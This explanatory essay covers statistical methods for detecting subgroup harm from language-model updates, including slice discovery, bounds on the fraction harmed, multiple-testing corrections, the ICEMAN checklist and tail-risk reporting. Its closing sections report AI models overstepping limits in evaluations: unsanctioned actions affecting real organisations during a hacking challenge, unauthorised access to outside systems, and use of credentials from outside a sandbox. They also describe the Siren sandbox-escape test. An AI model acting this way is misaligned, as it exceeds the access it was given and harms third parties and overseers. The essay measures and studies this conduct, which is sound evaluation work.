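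Slice discovery assumes that the harmed prompts lie close together in the embedding. This is plausible for harm from a filter that reacts to biology but less so for damage to rhyme, since an embedding may place a request for a sonnet about diabetes among medical questions. *FailureAtlas* (2025) reports that clusters often lack coherence and are hard to interpret. Newer methods therefore tag each case first and form slices from the tags. These slices are easy to describe but numerous. With 20 yes-or-no tags, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 triples. *HiBug2* (2025) searches the combinations faster, but this does not make a chance finding less likely. Neither approach can find harm to a kind of prompt that is missing from the test data. Developers should treat any slice the software finds as a hypothesis to test on fresh data.

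A slice can also mislead about why people were harmed. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives the example of a system that shows more concrete funding pitches to people who like concreteness. Suppose everyone reacts in the same way, and each extra bit of concreteness helps more than the last. People who like concreteness will then seem to respond more strongly to added concreteness, merely because their pitches were already more concrete. Similarly, an update that lengthens every answer might seem to annoy experts most, when their answers were already the longest and anyone with answers that long would be annoyed by more. Comparing experts with other users whose answers were equally long before the update would distinguish the effect of expertise from the effect of answer length.

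### Rankings for a single prompt

The most ambitious applications to language models estimate a separate comparison for every prompt. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and its main leaderboard averages these votes across all prompts. Requests for SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable ranking for SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would need around a million votes in total.

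Their alternative learns from all the votes at once. They took a small language model and replaced its last layer, so that it reads a prompt z and produces a score θ(z) for each of 130 models instead of more text. They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes to predict the winner with the formula

probability that B beats A on prompt z = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z)))

They then tested it on 41,507 other votes. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these somewhat better than chance, and the best prompt-specific model's gain over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's gain over chance. They also built a router that sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted score. The router took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. Differences between prompts were therefore large enough to be useful for choosing a model.

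A developer could include the old and new versions of a chatbot among the models and look for prompts where the new version's predicted score is lower. But a prediction for a rare kind of prompt comes mostly from votes on other prompts, so it has the same weakness as shrinkage. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds confidence intervals to such rankings and finds that many apparent differences between models are not statistically meaningful, although one model ranked clearly first on highly specific prompts. Differences between two versions of one chatbot will be even harder to establish because they are usually smaller than differences between two companies' models.

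*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related approach to estimate how much a change in an instruction's wording helps or hurts on each query, after allowing for the query's difficulty. The method represents instructions and queries as embeddings, and assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the instruction's embedding. That assumption may not hold for an instruction such as "never write verse", which would ruin the responses to a few requests and not affect the rest.

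### What no sample size reveals

Suppose a perfect A/B test with unlimited data finds that 80% of users are satisfied with the old version and 80% with the new one. The fraction harmed is the share of users who would be satisfied with the old version but not the new one. The test cannot determine this fraction, because many different values fit the results.

| Share of users who would be | No one harmed | Two reactions unrelated | As many harmed as possible |
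|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with both versions | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Satisfied with the old version only (harmed) | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Satisfied with the new version only (helped) | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Satisfied with neither | 20% | 4% | 0% |

In every column, the first and second rows add up to 80%, and so do the first and third. An A/B test shows only those two sums.

The limits follow from simple arithmetic. Let p0 be the success rate of the old version and p1 that of the new one. Some cases succeed with both versions, so they cancel out when we subtract one rate from the other:

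p0 − p1 = fraction harmed − fraction helped

The fraction helped can't be negative, so the fraction harmed must be at least p0 − p1, and it can't be negative either. Every harmed case succeeds with the old version, so the fraction harmed is at most p0. Every harmed case also fails with the new version, so the fraction is at most 1 − p1. Together,

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

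If both versions succeed 80% of the time, the share of people harmed is between 0 and 20%. If satisfaction with poems falls from 80% to 70%, the intervention harmed between 10% and 30% of the people who asked for poems.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these are the tightest limits the success rates alone can give. More data would estimate p0 and p1 more precisely but would not narrow the gap between the limits. Kallus argues that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'". If 80% of users are satisfied with each version, the average effect on the worst-off tenth could be anything from zero to a loss of 100 percentage points.

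Knowing more about each case can narrow the range of possible harm. The developer calculates the limits within each slice and averages them, weighted by each slice's share of cases. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard, and both versions succeed on 98% of the easy ones and 8% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is still 80%. But at most 2% of the easy requests and 8% of the hard ones can have gone from success to failure, so the overall maximum drops from 20% to 3.2%. Slices can also raise the minimum. If the success rate falls by 5 points on half of all requests and rises by 5 points on the other half, the average effect is zero, but the intervention must have harmed at least 2.5% of cases.

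Kallus shows that the two limits meet only in extreme cases, such as when the features perfectly predict how every request would turn out with one of the versions. Features that only separate requests with 90% success from requests with 70% success don't reduce the upper limit, because the failure rates of 10% and 30% still average 20%.

For a chatbot, part of the fraction harmed may be due to luck. Suppose every prompt has an 80% chance of a good answer, and a developer draws two answers to each prompt from the same version. The first answer will be good and the second bad for about 16% of prompts. A more useful measure is the number of prompts for which the chance of a good answer fell.

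### Asking the same prompt many times

A model can respond to the same prompt any number of times without remembering its earlier responses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that experiments on people rarely allow this, since a person can't completely forget an earlier thought and a doctor can't undo a treatment. The paper uses about 1,000 answers from each model to every question in one mathematics test.

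Suppose the old version has an 80% chance of success on every prompt. The new version succeeds every time on half the prompts and 60% of the time on the rest. Both average 80%, so a test with one answer per prompt would show no difference in the average. With 100 answers per prompt from each version, the developer would see that success had fallen by about 20 points on half the prompts. The standard error of the change on a single prompt would be between 4 and 6 points.

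Fewer answers are enough to estimate how much the effects vary across prompts. With ten answers per prompt from each version and success rates near 80%, chance alone gives the measured effects a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true effects have one of about 9 points (√(20² − 17.9²)). The developer can use this estimate as the spread t in the shrinkage formula instead of guessing. As with slices, chance will partly determine which prompts have the worst measured effects. The developer can avoid the resulting bias by using one batch of answers to choose the prompts and another to measure the loss on them.

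Repeating a prompt could also reveal an effect of SynthID-Text that an average over prompts would hide, since a single key may favour a worse opening for a particular prompt. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a poem with either of two words, one of which leads to a good poem 90% of the time and the other 70%. Without the watermark, 80% of the poems are good. If one tournament round favours the worse word, the model picks that word 75% of the time, and the share of good poems falls to 75%. To measure this loss, the developer should generate all the watermarked answers with the key that users will actually get. Reliably detecting a 5-point loss on one prompt takes about 1,000 answers with the watermark and 1,000 without, which is practical if software can grade the poems but not if poets have to grade them.

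Repeating the prompt doesn't reveal how a user would have reacted to the answer they never saw. Someone can compare two poems side by side, but a person who has acted on one piece of medical advice can't go back and act on another. Athey and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for live tests. Both versions answer the prompt, and the software shows the user one answer at random and records the features of both. The user still rates only one answer, but the developer can group requests by how the two answers differed, for example where the new version's advice was much less cautious, and compare the ratings of users who saw each version. This gives the average effect on such requests. The number of users who would have been better off with the other answer can still be narrowed only to the range between Kallus's limits.

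## Telling a real subgroup harm from a chance one

A developer who tests many slices will usually find some that seem to have got worse, even if the intervention harmed none of them. The best-known demonstration comes from medicine. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988) describes ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. About half, chosen at random, took aspirin every day for a month, and the rest took dummy pills. Over five weeks, heart attacks, strokes and related causes killed 9.4% of the patients on aspirin and 11.8% of the others, so aspirin clearly saved lives.

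The trialists then sorted the patients by star sign. EBCTCG, a group of cancer trialists, gives the numbers of deaths in *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table it compiled as a warning.

| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on dummy pills | Odds of death with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% higher |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 | 28% lower |
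| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower |

Aspirin seemed to do nothing for Geminis and Librans, or even to harm them. An interaction test would not have exposed the mistake, because the effect in these two signs differs from the effect in the other ten by about three standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.003. But the researchers picked this pair from 66 possible pairs after seeing the results. Multiplying 0.003 by 66 gives about 0.2, so it is not very surprising that some pair showed a difference this large.

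Few people would believe the result for star signs, but a chance result in a more plausible subgroup is harder to dismiss. In ISIS-2, aspirin also seemed not to help diabetics or people who had already had a heart attack, and these differences were about as strong as the one for star signs. The investigators doubted both. Among people with a previous heart attack, 38 of 1,454 on aspirin had another heart attack in hospital, compared with 66 of 1,483 on placebo, so aspirin evidently helped prevent further heart attacks in this group.

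### How false alarms add up

If an intervention harms none of 40 slices and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

On average, there will be one false loss and one false gain. The chance of at least one false loss is 64% (1 − 0.975⁴⁰).

These figures assume that the slices are independent. Slices that share prompts tend to raise false alarms together, so the chance of at least one false alarm is somewhat lower. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which four models answer the same questions, which makes six pairs to compare. Six independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, but in a simulation the figure was about 19%.

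### Writing the slices down first

The simplest remedy is to test fewer slices. With three slices and no real harm in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. The developer should choose the slices before seeing any results and predict in writing whether each slice's score will rise or fall, because chance produces gains as often as losses.

A good reason to expect harm also makes a significant result more believable. Suppose a developer thinks a change has a 50% chance of making a model worse at sonnets and a 1% chance of making it worse at spreadsheet formulas. If each test has 80% power and both show a significant loss, the loss on sonnets is 97% likely to be real, compared with only 24% for the loss on formulas.

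The drawback is that a plan covers only the harms somebody thought of. A developer can still look at other slices, but should treat any losses there as suspicions to check.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 slices, each p-value must be below 0.00125 (0.05 ÷ 40), which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% at most. But the loss on a slice must now reach 3.2 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. A test that had 80% power before the correction has about 33% afterwards, and getting back to 80% takes roughly twice as much data.

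The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, it limits the expected proportion of false findings among everything flagged, where Bonferroni limits the chance of any false finding at all. The developer ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and gives each rank its own cutoff:

cutoff for rank k = 0.05 × k / number of tests

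The developer then finds the last slice whose p-value is no higher than its cutoff, and flags that slice and every slice above it. Here is an invented example with ten slices, all of which showed losses.

| Rank | Slice | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sonnets | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Song lyrics | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Short stories | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
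| 4 | Translation | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Speeches | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | Five others | 0.20 or more | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without correction, the developer would flag five slices. Bonferroni flags only sonnets. Benjamini–Hochberg flags sonnets, song lyrics and short stories. It includes song lyrics, which just miss their own cutoff, because they rank above short stories, which pass.

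*Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in language models, applied both kinds of correction to the same results. Many of its findings remained statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and fewer did after a variant of Bonferroni.

The lenient method allows some false findings, and whether it flags a slice depends on which other slices are in the list. If the developer added 30 slices that the change could not affect, the cutoff for short stories would drop from 0.015 to 0.00375, and only sonnets would still be flagged.

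### Testing again on new data

A developer can also search for harm in one part of the data and check it in another, as the honest trees in a causal forest do. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a finding can shrink when checked this way. They looked for patterns in the mistakes that Claude Haiku 4.5 made on questions about long documents, using 34 properties of the questions and documents. In the first part of the data, the error rate differed by at least 10 percentage points for 20 of the properties. Only one of these differences was significant, even without correction for multiple comparisons. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on examples dense in names, but in the second part of the data the difference was 5 points.

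Splitting the data makes each test weaker. If a test on the full data would detect a loss 80% of the time, a test on each half will detect it only about half the time, and both tests will detect it about a quarter of the time. Repantis and colleagues also warn that splitting the same results again in a different way does not count as independent confirmation.

With language models, the developer can usually do better by writing new prompts and running both versions on them. Suppose the developer screens 40 slices without any correction, then uses new prompts to retest every slice that shows a significant loss. The retest counts only losses and has a 5% false alarm rate. If no slice is really harmed, the chance that both tests flag the same slice is about 5%, the same as with Bonferroni. But the developer can make the retest as large as necessary. If the screen has 80% power and the retest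 95%, together they find a real loss 76% of the time, compared with 33% for Bonferroni on the first data alone.

In medicine, a retest may require a new trial, and ISIS-2 took almost three years to recruit its patients. Retesting an AI system on sonnets may be quicker, since the new prompts might take a week to write. However, new prompts can't confirm harm that depends on who the users are, such as the effect of flattery on someone in a manic episode. If the developer has already released the change, it may also harm people during the retest.

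### What medicine learned about subgroup claims

Few medical researchers retest their subgroup claims. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 64 trials whose abstracts made 117 subgroup claims. Only 46 claims had a significant interaction test. The trial researchers had planned 13 of those 46 analyses in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. Later studies had tried to confirm five of the 46 claims, and none succeeded.

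Other reviews are similarly discouraging. Patsopoulos, Tatsioni and Ioannidis (2007) examined claims that a gene affects men and women differently. Of the 60 claims that seemed best supported, only one replicated consistently in at least two other studies. Liu, Ioannidis and colleagues (2019), in *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews*, found significant differences in 7 of 65 comparisons between age groups, where chance alone would produce about three. They also cite an earlier review in which 7% of 109 comparisons between the sexes were significant, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

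*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) counted 4,148 subgroup effects in 379 cancer trials. Only one of the trials had corrected for the number of tests. Trials that missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than trials that met it, as one would expect if some researchers were looking for a positive result to report after the main one failed.

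These reviews don't prove that real subgroup differences are rare. There were only five attempts at confirmation, and a small follow-up study can easily miss a real difference. Some subgroup harms are well supported. In a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, treatment lowered the risk of bleeding to death by 32% in patients treated within an hour of injury and by 21% in those treated after one to three hours, but raised it by 44% in those treated later. The p-value for the difference between these groups was below 0.0001.

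### The ICEMAN criteria

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, introduced a checklist for judging claims of this kind, known as ICEMAN. They started with 36 criteria from earlier publications, and a panel of methodologists reduced these to five main questions for a single trial:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
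2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few subgroups, or correct for the number?
5. If the subgroups come from dividing up a continuous quantity such as age, did the researchers avoid arbitrary cutoffs?

Each question has four possible answers, two that lower the claim's credibility and two that raise it. For the third question, a p-value above 0.05 is the worst answer and one of 0.005 or less is the best. For the fourth, testing more than ten factors without a correction is the worst. The user then gives an overall rating, which corresponds roughly to the chance that the difference is real: very low (under 25%), low (25–50%), moderate (51–75%) or high (over 75%).

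The manual *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020) advises basing the rating on the weak answers. One answer in the worst category usually limits a claim to moderate credibility, and two limit it to low. The finding about tranexamic acid rates as moderate. The researchers said they had predicted the direction, but there was little earlier evidence and they were surprised that late treatment did harm. When Sherry and colleagues applied the checklist to 101 claims from cancer trials, 94 rated as low or very low, seven as moderate and none as high.

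Nobody has yet shown that claims with high ratings are confirmed more often, because so few subgroup claims are retested. Schandelmaier and colleagues designed the checklist only for claims that a subgroup difference exists, and they point out that a claim of no difference would need other criteria.

### When a test could not have found the harm

A developer can easily run a test that misses a real subgroup difference. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a system on 40 slices, with 200 ratings per version in each slice, and the new version lowers the share of good ratings for poems from 80% to 70%. An uncorrected test of poems alone detects the loss about 64% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for the 40 slices, it does so 18% of the time. If the slice were instead "creative writing", and only half of its requests were for poems, the loss in that slice would be 5 points and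 the corrected test would detect it about 2% of the time.

A developer might make all these choices for respectable reasons, since correcting for 40 tests looks rigorous and broad slices are easier to define. But the developer would then report no significant differences between 40 kinds of task, and a reader might take that as strong evidence that poems were safe.

Repantis and colleagues tested how often their own method misses real error patterns. The method had confirmed no patterns in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. They then simulated data of the same sizes with one real pattern built in. With the larger sample, the method confirmed a 10-point difference in error rates only 3.7% of the time. For the method to confirm a difference 80% of the time, the difference had to reach about 36 points with the larger sample and about 46 points with the smaller one.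 They therefore say that their results cannot rule out moderate differences.

Medicine has the same problem. *Description of subgroup reporting in clinical trials of chronic diseases* notes that researchers use subgroup analyses partly to reassure people that a treatment works for everyone, although single trials are rarely large enough to measure effects in subgroups precisely. Of 189 reviews in Liu and colleagues' sample that planned to compare age groups, 162 did not report doing so, most often because there was too little data. Counting only published differences would miss whatever those analyses might have found.

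*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* recommends confidence intervals over significance tests for judging effects in subgroups. In the example with 200 ratings, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% interval from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 7.8. A developer who reported that interval would show that poems might have got noticeably worse.

### Who should have to prove what

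When the evidence is unclear, someone has to bear the burden of proof. A change can be treated as harmless until whoever suspects harm shows it with a test, or as suspect until the developer uses a test to rule out a serious loss.

The case for putting the burden of proof on the person who suspects harm is that most alarms from a broad search are false, and acting on them can hurt the people they were meant to protect. The ICEMAN manual describes an early trial of aspirin for people whose blood flow to the brain had been briefly blocked. The drug seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women, so many doctors withheld it from women for years, until later studies failed to find the difference. A developer who reversed an update for every slice that looked worse would similarly deprive users of real improvements. A strict burden on the developer may also be impractical. Suppose the developer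 must show that none of 40 slices has lost more than an agreed margin. Even if all 40 are harmless and each has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that they all pass is about 0.01%. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly three times as many ratings in every slice.

On the other hand, it is unfair to make users prove harm when only the developer has the data and both versions of the model. For example, users can't switch off the text watermark that Anthropic announced for Claude in August 2026, so they can't test whether it harms them. The developer also chose to make the change and usually benefits from it, while the users who lose may gain nothing. Putting the burden of proof on users also gives the developer a reason to run small tests, since a test that finds nothing counts in its favour.

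The decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The ISIS-2 trialists estimated that giving streptokinase, the other drug in their trial, to people it could not help might cause one or two deaths per thousand. Failing to give streptokinase and aspirin to people they could help might lead to about 50 deaths per thousand. By those estimates, treatment is worthwhile if there is more than about a 4% chance that it works (2 ÷ 52), which is far less certainty than a significance test requires. The same reasoning applies to suspected harm. If a bad update could lead someone to stop taking their medication, and the alternative is to delay it by a week, a modest chance of harm is reason enough to wait.

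The burden of proof should also depend on how the suspicion arose. If the developer had a specific reason to expect harm before the test, as with a biology filter's effect on biologists, it should have to rule out a serious loss. If the harm only turned up in a search through subgroups, it is reasonable to doubt it until a second test confirms it. The developer should still have to run that test, because it takes little effort and often nobody else can run it.

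### A worked claim about sonnets

Suppose a developer introduces a decoding rule that discards any word the model assigns a probability below 5%. Readers compare answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, on 200 prompts in each of 40 slices. They prefer the old version's sonnets 59% of the time. Across the other 39 slices, they prefer each version half the time.

The interaction test gives a p-value of 0.012, far above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00125. Benjamini–Hochberg would not flag sonnets either, unless at least nine other slices had p-values about as low. A developer who stopped there would report no significant differences between slices.

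The explanation is plausible, since a rhyme or a striking image often depends on an unlikely word. But if someone thought of it only after seeing the result, it counts for little under ICEMAN. So the developer writes down the prediction that the rule makes sonnets worse, and commissions 400 new prompts from people who have not seen the first results. One trained reader judges each pair, at $7.50 per judgement and $3,000 in total. This time readers prefer the old version 57.5% of the time, and the p-value for the difference from the other slices is 0.003.

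| ICEMAN question | After the search of 40 slices | After the test on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | Definitely no | Definitely yes, in a dated plan |
| Earlier evidence? | Little or none | Strong, from the first test |
| Interaction test | 0.012, chance a likely explanation | 0.003, chance an unlikely explanation |
| Few subgroups tested? | Definitely no, 40 | Definitely yes, one |
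| Arbitrary cutoffs avoided? | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Credibility | Very low | High |

The last question would apply if the claim were about "poems under 20 lines", because someone would have had to choose the number 20.

The developer could strengthen the claim further by testing the rule at other thresholds. If losing the discarded words damages the sonnets, discarding words below 10% should do more harm than discarding those below 5%, and a threshold of 2% should do less. Such a trend would add confidence in the claim, as a steady trend across subgroups does under ICEMAN.

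If the change had been a watermark proven to be non-distortionary, the proof would already be evidence against the claim, so even a significant loss would warrant more doubt until it had appeared with several keys.

Even if the test on new prompts had failed to confirm the harm, the developer could not have said that the rule was safe for sonnets. If readers had preferred the old version only 51% of the time, the 95% interval would have run from about 46% to 56%, and a 56% preference could mean a worse sonnet for about one prompt in eight.

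## Reporting distributions in quality and safety evaluations

A developer that has confirmed a loss on sonnets still has to report it where readers will see it. The overall mean will barely reflect the loss, so the developer needs to publish other results alongside the mean.

Suppose an intervention raises the score by 0.5 points on nine tasks and lowers it by 4.5 on a tenth task. The mean change is (9 × 0.5 − 4.5) / 10 = 0. The lower-tail mean, the average over the worst-off share of cases, is −4.5 for the worst 10% of tasks. Readers who see both numbers can tell that a task got much worse, though not which one.

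Other summaries of the same change give different impressions. If all ten tasks scored 6 out of 10 before the change, nine now score 6.5 and one scores 1.5.

| Summary of the ten scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 |
| Median | 6 | 6.5 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 6 | 1.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.075 |
| Atkinson index | 0 | 0.19 |

By the median, the change is an improvement.

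### What each measure is good for

A quantile is the score that a given share of cases fall below. The median is the 50% quantile. Quantiles are easy to explain, and one corrupted score hardly changes them, but they don't reflect how bad the cases beyond them are. If the worst 4% of answers go from mediocre to dangerous, the 5% quantile doesn't change.

The lower-tail mean does reflect this, and it doesn't require anyone to define slices. Investors call it conditional value at risk. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm from language models, compares models by their mean risk, the spread of that risk, and the mean over the worst 5% of prompts, which is its main safety measure. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the lower-tail mean as a training target. A setting controls how large the tail is, and a smaller tail should make the model more cautious.

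A worst-slice score is the lowest result among a set of named slices. It is the most useful measure for deciding what to repair, because it identifies the task with the lowest result. But it depends on how the slices are drawn. If poems are grouped with other creative writing, the score can miss damage to poems.

Stochastic dominance compares two versions without choosing a cutoff. One version dominates another if, whatever score you pick, at least as many of its answers reach that score. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then prefer the dominant version. In the example neither version dominates, since more tasks reach 6.5 under the new version but fewer reach 5. A weaker form, second-order dominance, compares the averages of the worst tenth, the worst fifth and so on up to the whole. The old version wins on this test because its worst half averages 6, compared with 5.5 for the new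 one, and no share has a higher average under the new version. People who would turn down a gamble that left their average unchanged should therefore keep the old version. However, many real comparisons have no winner even by the weaker test.

Inequality indices come from the study of incomes. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two randomly chosen scores, divided by twice the mean. The Atkinson index depends on a chosen level of aversion to inequality. At the level used in the table, a score of 4.875 on every task would be as good as the uneven scores after the change. That is 19% below their mean of 6, which gives an index of 0.19. A developer can use these indices to track whether a chatbot serves speakers of different languages equally well, but they are poor measures of harm because both would fall to zero if an update made every answer equally terrible.

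All these measures can describe either the scores or the changes in scores between versions, and the results can differ. Suppose a new version lowers the score from 9 to 3 on half of all prompts and raises it from 3 to 9 on the other half. The distribution of scores is unchanged, so every summary of it is too, but the lower-tail mean of the changes is −6. Computing the changes requires both versions to answer the same prompts. Live users see only one version, so the fraction harmed stays uncertain.

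### A model table of results

Most readers will learn more from a table of slices than from any index. The results below are invented to illustrate a live test in which users rated about 80% of answers as good. Each request belongs to one slice, and differences are in percentage points.

| Slice | Ratings per version | Difference | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 50,000 | −0.1 | −0.6 to +0.4 | 0.7 |
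| Coding | 15,000 | +0.2 | −0.7 to +1.1 | 1.3 |
| Translation | 2,000 | −0.5 | −3.0 to +2.0 | 3.5 |
| Poems | 1,000 | −6.0 | −9.5 to −2.5 | 5.0 |
| Requests in Zulu | 100 | +1.0 | −10.1 to +12.1 | 15.8 |
| Everything else | 31,900 | 0.0 | −0.6 to +0.6 | 0.9 |

Poems clearly got worse. Requests in Zulu have the best measured result, +1.0, but the test is least informative about them, because it would have missed even a 10-point loss more often than not. Without the last two columns, a reader might well find the +1.0 reassuring.

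A note under the table should state which slices the developer chose before seeing the data, how many other slices the developer looked at, and who or what judged the answers. If the developer shrank the estimates, the table should also include the raw ones.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Developers can fairly object to publishing their worst slice because chance alone can make it look bad. Suppose an intervention changes nothing, and a developer measures its effect on 100 slices, each with a standard error of 2 points. The worst slice will show a loss of about 5 points on average. The loss would be about 3 points with 10 slices and about 6.5 with 1,000. A developer that checks more slices therefore reports a larger loss, which gives developers that want to look good a reason to check fewer.

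The simplest remedy is to publish the loss expected from chance alone beside the measured loss. A loss of 5.4 on the worst of 100 slices is not alarming if chance alone would produce a loss of about 5. Readers would know to take a loss of 12 seriously, though the developer should still retest that slice on new prompts.

The lower-tail mean of the changes has the same fault more severely, because it averages over single prompts. With ten answers per prompt from each version and success rates near 80%, the worst tenth of the measured changes would average about −31 points even if nothing had changed. In that case, a second batch of answers to those same prompts would show an average change of about zero, so the developer should report the loss from the second batch.

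A developer can also publish a limit on how bad the tail might be. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses a set of test cases to calculate upper bounds that hold with high probability for quantiles, tail means and inequality indices. To bound a quantile, a developer can draw 59 cases at random. The chance that none of them comes from the worst 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all cases are worse than the worst one in the sample. With 299 cases, the developer can be equally confident that at most 1% are worse. This reasoning holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

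A bound on the tail mean also requires a limit on how harmful a case can be. Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 10, and the worst of 299 cases scores 4. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of all cases are worse than 4, and those might all score 10. The average over the worst 5% is therefore at most (1 × 10 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 5.2. Such bounds hold only for cases like those in the sample, so a bound based on office workers' requests may not hold for requests from a teenager in a crisis.

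### Two meanings of a 3% failure rate

Safety evaluations often report the share of test scenarios in which a model did something it should not have done. A rate of 3% might mean that the model fails 3% of the time in every scenario, or that it always fails in 3% of scenarios and never in the rest. If a developer runs each of 1,000 scenarios once, it will see about 30 failures either way, but it can tell the two cases apart by running each scenario ten times.

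| Failures in ten runs | Scenarios, if every scenario fails 3% of the time | Scenarios, if 3% always fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 737 | 970 |
| One | 228 | 0 |
| Two | 32 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 3 | 0 |
| Ten | 0 | 30 |

There is a cheaper check, which is to rerun only the 30 scenarios that failed. About one will fail again if the failures are spread evenly, and all 30 will if they are concentrated. Most models should fall somewhere in between. If p is the overall failure rate and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, then

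chance that a failed scenario fails again = p + (1 − p) × ρ

If 12 of the 30 fail again, that chance is 40%, and ρ is about 0.38.

The remedy depends on how the failures are distributed. If they are concentrated, someone should read the 30 scenarios, look for what they have in common, and fix it. Running the model several times and taking the majority result would not help, because the model fails these scenarios every time. If the failures are spread evenly, there is no faulty scenario to find, but checking each action before it takes effect would help, as would giving the model fewer permissions.

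The distribution of failures also affects who is at risk. If a 3% failure rate is spread evenly across runs, someone who runs an agent 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If the failures are concentrated in certain tasks, most users will never see one, but a few will see one every time they do a particular task.

Two incidents from 2026 illustrate the difference. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The runs were apparently all of the same challenge, so a tester who ran it once would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions.

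The other case involved four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The search found no other case as severe as these four. All four came from evaluations built by one partner, which told Claude that it had no internet access although a configuration error had given it access. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny but uninformative failure rate, because almost none of those transcripts had the error that made the incidents possible. The news site btw.media made a similar point about an earlier count of three incidents in 141,006 runs, which differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date.

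### The 3.1% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandboxes in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

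The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, has a section on sandbox escapes. Two weeks after the release, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described Anthropic's sandbox test, Siren. Each scenario gives the model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that the test has 26 flawed sandboxes of several types and more than 1,700 scenarios. According to the report, the instructions may add pressure, such as urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to. The models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

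Siren distinguishes between reaching or trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation, which a single failure rate would combine. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the first happened in 21% to 32% of scenarios and the third in 0.6% to 1.6%. The 3.1% figure lies between these ranges, so it is probably the rate for the second. An evaluator could truthfully report that the model misbehaves in about a quarter of scenarios or in about one in a hundred, depending on the definition of misbehaviour.

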